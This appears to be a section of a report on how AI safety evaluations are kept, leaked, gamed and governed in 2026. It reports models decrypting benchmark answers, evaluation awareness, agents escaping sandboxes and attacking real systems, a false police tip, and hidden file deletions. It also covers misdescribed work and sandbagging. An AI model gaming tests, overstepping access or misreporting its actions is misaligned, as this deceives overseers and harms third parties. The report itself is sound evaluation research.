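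*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes that developers also filter descriptions of particular evaluations, training environments and monitoring methods out of training data. A model that had never read how a test works might be worse at recognizing it. Cam acknowledges that the case relies heavily on intuition and that experiments are still in progress. Filtering would also do little if the model could look up the same descriptions during a test.

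### Sending secret items to a developer

A steward can keep its test items private, as the security company Gray Swan does with the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results launched in December 2026. This keeps the test off the web, but after one round of testing on a closed model, the model's developer could have every question, though not the marking scheme.

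Testers therefore ask developers not to keep what they send. OpenAI offers some outside testers "zero-data retention where needed", which means it does not store their prompts or the model's replies. The tester usually can't check that the developer has kept this promise, just as NIST could not check that participants in its translation tests had deleted the texts. Deletion also removes logs that developers use to detect misuse and investigate accidents, and a tester who repeatedly asks a model about weapons looks much like someone planning an attack.

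The strongest protection is to run the model where the developer cannot see the test items. This is easy for an open-weight model, since the tester can download it. For a closed model, the developer has to hand over the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, or install them in a facility that both sides trust. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation gets this protection if a developer gives it a copy of the model. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested an Anthropic model in a classified environment to see whether it would reveal sensitive nuclear information. A government may have no other choice if the test items are classified.

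But the developer then risks someone stealing the weights. It also can't read the failed answers, so it learns less about what to fix.

### Writing new items each time

A steward can also write new items for each round, so there is nothing to leak beforehand. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make anonymous models break their safety rules. In the round of November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

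Those two figures are comparable because they come from the same competition. Comparing them with figures from an earlier round would be much less reliable, since the attackers and their methods change between rounds. The steward has protected the test items by giving up the fixed material that made NIST's progress tests useful.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a new test that initially had no answer key to leak. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, Zero Energy, which is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness, so the model has to find its own way in. Both GPT-6 models solved it with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test. The record of a successful run is now an answer key that AISI has to protect like any other.

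### Agents that look for the answers

BrowseComp is a public test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Its answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, so a model may come across them by accident. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases the model recognised the test, then deliberately found and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence of the model's ability to find obscure information.

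AISI also measured how often each of the five frontier models cheated in the cybersecurity tests. It counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model reads the full record of each run to find such cases. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with attempts in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. Some models searched the internet for existing solutions, and some checked whether the test software would reveal the answer.

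If all 67 of GPT-5.4's attempts to cheat had produced undeserved successes, its success rate would have been 14 percentage points too high. To prevent such errors, AISI checks the runs behind its published capability results by hand. It describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor can miss cases. NIST's AI centre built a similar tool to search its own records, and found both leaked solutions and attempts to game the scoring in its agent benchmarks.

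Cutting off internet access should stop agents from searching for answers, but only if they can't get around the restriction. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Scores from such a test can't be accepted without checking, even if its questions had been kept secret.

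### Anthropic's tests on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four kinds. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. The company said the impact was minimal. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

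In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it filled in a police tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Philadelphia police said that the tip, dated July 18, had gone to spam and that nobody had investigated it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

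Automatic scoring can miss bad conduct. A scorer that checked only for logins and purchases could have passed this run, even though the model had given false evidence to the police. Catching the false evidence would have required either a rule that nobody had thought to write or a person to read the record.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders and makes scores easier to reproduce, since live websites change. But the evaluations can no longer directly measure what a model does on a real website. Anthropic will have to use copies or simulations, which a model may recognise more easily as tests. Scores from before and after October 2026 may therefore not be comparable, even on the same tasks.

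Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July, in which some of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

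### How often do agents cheat?

Gray Swan's tracker includes a benchmark for *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the task. The benchmark covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

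The table shows some of the results from December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

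The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), so a difference of a few points between two models may be chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be explained by chance.

Differences this large also affect how to interpret other tests. Suppose a programming benchmark has a loophole that lets an agent pass without solving the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash would probably exploit it much more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Gemini's score would be more inflated. A steward comparing the two models would need to find the loophole or check their successful runs.

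Cheating rates depend heavily on the scenarios. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated equally often. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on an unfinished benchmark from a group called Goodhart Labs, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. AISI's rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra don't show that OpenAI has almost eliminated cheating, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

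### Recognising a test nobody has seen

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is taking a test, which may change how it behaves. In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this recognition. They collected 1,000 prompts and conversation records from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test.

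The study reported its results as an *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen test record than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and always separating the two would give 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, got 0.83, while a small group of people got 0.92.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because tests have recognisable features. A scenario may be unusually tidy, for example, or offer a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. Such features let people tell which records came from tests without having seen the items before. A model can learn the same features from other tests and from papers about them, so an item that has never left the steward's computer can still look like a test.

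By the end of 2026, evaluators could also look inside a model for signs that it had recognised a test. An automated investigator examined records of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests, using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scored each record from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

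cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair criticism. If recognition made the model more careful, the test results would understate the risk in ordinary use, but the 43% figure alone doesn't show that it did.

peralice tried to measure the effect directly. The test environment gave models an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and tried the line in a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. It does suggest that a newer model's good behaviour in a test can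 depend on what the prompt says about the test.

Recognizing a test can also make a model's results look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's long agent tests and in similar situations in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea about the test's purpose.

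Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling the agent only that it was taking a test did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the test's true purpose raised the rate substantially, and giving a false purpose lowered it. This may partly explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured.

There is also evidence that a model can behave badly even when it has less reason to think it is being tested. After the July incidents, Anthropic changed the record of one exercise to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It found that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The exercise had asked for a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

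A steward therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed amount to every score, because the effect differs in direction between studies and in size between models. It is better to track the gap between tests and real use, as OpenAI is starting to do. But an outside steward rarely has records of real use, and the developer may have reasons not to share its own.

### Secrecy and outside checks

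Secrecy makes it harder to find a test's mistakes. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI found its flaws because they could read the problems and the hidden tests. If a private test had similar flaws, only its steward could find them, and the steward might be reluctant to look for them.

Even a scorer's own staff can misread a result. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that the scoring software had flagged as cheating, the flags at first looked like false alarms because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. An outsider with only the overall score could not have discovered the mistake or the correction.

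Publishing some safety tests could do harm even if no model ever trained on them. A test of whether a model can help make a dangerous virus may need to include an expert's correct answers, which would also help a person make one. A hacking test might include working attacks on software that people still use.

Stewards can publish part of the evidence. Gray Swan keeps its test items private but releases results for each model and environment, and it has a procedure for reporting errors. Outsiders can check the arithmetic but can't judge whether each scenario is fair. Outside checks would be particularly valuable because Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, although it pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

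Efroni (2026) instead released all the tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, along with records of the agents' runs. Other researchers can inspect them, but later models may also train on them. Efroni adapted a set of programming tasks so that each contained a known loophole, and software could detect whether an agent used it. This avoids relying on people or language models to judge what counts as cheating.

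A steward of a dangerous test could instead let a few independent experts read the items under a confidentiality agreement and publish their findings. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file, which would let the experts confirm later that nobody had changed the items, without revealing anything about them. This works only if the experts are free to criticise both the steward and the developer. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work.

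### The FrontierMath dispute

In January 2025, a dispute over a mathematics test showed what can go wrong when outsiders don't know who has access. The test, FrontierMath, is a collection of original, very difficult problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI kept almost all the problems private, and the leading models at the time solved less than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its FrontierMath paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

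A contractor for Epoch AI, writing as Meemi on the forum LessWrong, complained in January that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Carina Hong, then a graduate student at Stanford, said that six major contributors had not known that OpenAI would have access to the test while other developers would not. Most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

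Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the group should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors earlier. The contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI was preparing a held-back set to check the results.

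OpenAI's researcher Nat McAleese denied that the company had used FrontierMath to develop o3. He wrote that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after finalizing the training data, and had looked at the results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, personally believed o3's score was genuine, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it finished its own evaluation.

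In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The lower score did not show whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model was not the one from December, OpenAI had probably let the earlier model use more computing power, and the two scores came from different versions of the problem set.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise. But the problems were kept secret to make the score credible, and OpenAI was the only company ranked by the test that had access to them. Other developers could not use the problems to prepare, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had done so. A written agreement and earlier disclosure would have let readers decide how much weight to give the 25% score.

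The held-back set was a sensible remedy, but a small one. Epoch AI planned to include 50 problems in it and give OpenAI the questions without the solutions. If a model solved 25% of the other 250 problems, its score on those 50 could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance. The set could therefore have exposed a score that came mostly from training on the answers, but it could easily have missed an inflation of five points.

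## What replaces a danger test that models now pass?

A danger test loses much of its value once models can pass it, even if it stays secret. The developer can no longer use the test to argue that its model is safe to release, whereas a saturated test of ordinary ability can no longer be used to rank models.

That argument depends on the test being easier than the dangerous task it stands for. Making a biological weapon takes knowledge of virology, but also laboratory skill, materials and a long series of steps that can each fail. A model that can't answer questions about virology is unlikely to be much help with the rest, so a low score on a sound test helps to rule the danger out. A high score doesn't show that the danger is real, because a model that answers every question may still be little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

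Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report of the kind developers publish with a new model, gives an example. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, human experts averaged 0.22 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test, and the card gives scores from both versions for two older models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. The change would matter in a ranking but hardly matters for safety, because all these scores are more than twice the experts' average and none of them could support a claim that the model lacks the knowledge.

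Low scores can be uninformative too, if the test is unsound. Another test asks models to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one virus out of ten. But Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't, and it plans to drop the test from future system cards.

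### How much does a run of failures rule out?

Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 30 independent attempts. Its true success rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, the tester can rule out only success rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 straight failures.

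A success rate of 9.5% could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Twenty attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success, although the attacker would have to recognise which attempt worked.

Repeated attempts at the same task are often not independent evidence about other tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, runs each model six times on every task in its main suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If the 30 failures came from six attempts at each of five tasks, and success depended entirely on the task, the tester would in effect have only five observations, and the model might still be able to do up to 45% of tasks of that kind.

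The calculation also assumes that the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would. A model might succeed 40% of the time with good tools and prompts, but only 1% of the time with the testers' setup. The testers would then have a 74% chance of seeing 30 failures in 30 attempts and reporting a limit of 9.5%. That limit would be correct for their setup, but a skilled attacker's success rate would be about four times as high. More attempts with the same setup would make the testers more confident without revealing the attacker's success rate.

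Refusals can mislead testers in the same way, because a model that won't answer gets the same score as one that can't. Anthropic therefore ran several biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards against harmful requests removed. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. A model that recognises a test might also hold back.

### Assuming the worst at the lower threshold

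Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce, world-class expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

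Anthropic no longer tries to show that its leading models fall below the lower threshold. In 2025, under an earlier set of thresholds, it had already been unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a catalogue entry for its *System card* on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In September 2026 it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-1, and it treated the model as if it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, takes the same approach.

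The case for release then depends on safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards include software that blocks dangerous exchanges as they happen, rewards for people who report ways around it, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Anthropic called the remaining risk from Mythos 5.1 in this category low but not negligible.

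When models saturate a danger test, it is sensible to assume they have the dangerous ability, because a mistake would then inconvenience some users rather than leave a dangerous ability unguarded. But this assumption makes the safeguards much more important, so a steward has to test them at least as thoroughly as it once tested the model's knowledge.

Anthropic described a saturated test of another danger less cautiously. In a simulation of covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. Those are good reasons not to conclude that the model is dangerous, but they don't show that it is safe. A steward should decide before the test how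 an inconclusive result will count.

### Expert judgment at the higher threshold

Anthropic still argues that its models fall short of CB-2, but this argument relies heavily on human judgment. Specialists developed weapons scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few chemists and so much disagreement, a different panel could easily have produced different ratings.

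In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models, and only two teams had specialists in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team of non-specialists scored higher than one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model.

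That is limited evidence that the model can replace specialists, the concern of CB-2, because every team had the model and there was no comparison group to show how much it helped. A plausible plan for protecting a crop is also much easier to produce than a working weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic cleared Opus 5.5 partly because that model had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

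On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it also judged to be below CB-2. According to results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what number would have changed it. He expects that a model will one day make a sudden jump, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The doubt is reasonable, because a developer that mainly compares each model with the previous one can clear a series of small improvements even if the last model is far more dangerous than the first. A jump could also come from users finding a way round a model's weaknesses after the experts had finished.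 The feasibility scores suggest that Mythos 5.2 was some way short of the danger level, but readers can't tell how far without knowing whether a score of 5 or 8 would have been too high.

The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that a later one referred to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but anyone comparing its decisions over time has to check which wording applied.

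### Asking the developer's staff

Evaluators have also consulted developers' staff when judging whether a model could automate or greatly speed up AI research. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its own tests as a supplement. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again used a questionnaire and an interview, along with the model's strong performance on a task that involves quickly training a small language model.

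Staff can describe failures in daily work that no test includes, but they may misjudge how much a model helps them. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI tools change the value of their work. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times the value without the tools, but METR cautions that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

Uncertainty of that size matters when an estimate is close to a threshold. Anthropic cleared Mythos 5.1 partly because AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of the company's research. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR estimated that AI had sped up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross this threshold. With an estimate so close to two, the decision depends on what counts as "sustained" and how much of the change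 people attribute to AI.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A randomized trial can measure what a model adds because some participants work without it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

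Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models without the usual safety filters, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

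The main measure was whether someone completed three tasks that represent the central steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues found signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models were least helpful in assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

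The trial was too small for a task this hard. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is fairly good evidence against a huge effect for beginners using those models, but it is compatible with a doubling of the success rate.

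Computer-based tasks gave a much more alarming result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues had chosen models that did well on benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test. The contrast suggests that success on computer-based tasks can greatly overstate what a beginner will achieve in a laboratory, although the two studies used different tasks and participants.

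By the time Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, the models they had tested were out of date. For most of the trial, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

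A faster write-up would not have solved this, because an eight-week trial that began when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 would have ended in late October. Opus 5.5 was already out by then, and Mythos 5.2 followed two weeks later. Trials like this are probably better for checking how well cheaper tests predict real danger than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

### The upper limit of METR's tasks

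METR's main measure is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. It needs enough failures among those results to find where the success rate drops to half.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the top of the uncertainty range from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 long tasks.

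The improvement didn't last, and METR (2026) described the larger suite as "now nearly saturated" in its progress report for February. In a March note, METR (2026) added that no task was longer than 30 hours and that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

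In June, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried before, and METR (2026) reports that the tasks could not provide a limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and focus on the wrong measures of success. These observations are useful but don't give a number that a later model could exceed. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks.

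### Would harder tests solve the problem?

When speech recognisers did well on sentences read aloud, NIST and its sponsors moved on to broadcasts and telephone calls. A danger test that models now pass can likewise be replaced with a harder one. If a model fails the harder test, and the danger requires the ability that test measures, the developer can again argue that the model is safe.

Building such tests takes a lot of skilled work. If three experts each spend 30 hours on a task to establish how long it takes, 30 tasks need 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person. NIST could leave a gap between speech tests because little depended on the results. When a danger test saturates early, a developer may have to decide on a release without a replacement, which is one more reason to prepare the next test in advance.

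There is also a limit to how realistic a biology test can be. The most convincing test of whether a model can help make a weapon would be to make one with its help. Testers have to use substitutes instead, such as a safer virus or a plan to protect a crop, and when a model passes those, it is still unclear whether it could help make a weapon. Harder tasks are more promising for software and AI research, where many difficult tasks are harmless in themselves. For biological weapons, they can delay the point at which a developer has to rely on safeguards, but probably not for long.

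### Keeping the old tests

Developers can still use an old danger test to clear weaker models. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This comparison works only if the weaker model scores clearly below the stronger one and the decision about the stronger model was right.

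Contamination does less harm to a danger test than to an ordinary benchmark. A model that scores badly even on a leaked danger test probably lacks the ability, provided the score reflects its best performance. A high score is harder to interpret, but it should prompt further testing in any case.

The old tests matter most for open-weight models, whose developers have far fewer safeguards to fall back on if a model passes. METR has run its suite on several, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, as AISI found in computer security, they will soon reach scores that closed models have already passed. The developer of a closed model can respond to a bad result with filters and restricted access, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without those filters and train it not to refuse, and the developer can't take it back. Before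 release, testers should therefore try to remove the refusals themselves and give the model good tools.

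## Who can be trusted to hold frontier safety tests when governments change?

The American office that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities has always been at NIST, but it has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It kept publishing results after the first name change, until an instruction from the White House stopped it a year later.

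### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. No act of Congress created it, so a later administration could change its purpose without Congress's approval.

The institute's access to models depended on the companies. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let NIST test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. Even so, in late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published findings from their tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

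President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, complaining that national security had been used as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre would still rely on voluntary agreements and test for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models and oppose foreign rules that the department considered a burden on American companies.

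That autumn the centre compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated more misleading Chinese government narratives. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praises the centre for comparing the two countries' models in public.

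These reports show that the centre could still do technical work under a new government. They are weaker evidence of its independence, because they suited a government that wanted to promote American AI. A harder test would have been publishing a damaging report on an American company that the White House favoured.

### The halt to public reports

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models, and a week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while the government implemented the order. The *Journal*'s headline linked the move to growing concern about national security.

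Security is a reasonable argument for holding back some results. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network, or how testers got past its safeguards, could help an attacker do the same. A foreign government could also learn from it what American testers can and can't detect.

But that argument doesn't justify stopping every report. A steward can publish a score and describe the method while withholding the attack, as AISI does with some of its computer-security tests. The argument is weaker for findings on propaganda, because they don't help anyone build a weapon. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) cites reporting that the centre had stopped publishing those findings too.

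Members of both parties objected. On June 30, Senator Budd's office (2026) released the Republican senator's letter to the two White House officials responsible, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. Budd asked them to let the centre publish, arguing that its research helps American developers of models and benchmarks. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News on November 8. The centre had still not resumed publishing its reports.

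### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The June order created a second system of tests, which concerns only models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describe a voluntary process:

1. Several departments develop classified benchmarks, in consultation with NIST. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, is one of the agencies involved.
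2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Thirty days is too short to run a study like the eight-week laboratory trial with beginners. The order's benchmarks also would not cover biology, so a model could pass them and still be dangerous in ways they don't test.

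At the start of August, a White House official said the framework was finished on time and talks on next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many details remained confidential, and CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had not released it.

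The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for access to the government's AI evaluation framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the disclosure as only "very partly" revealing. In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

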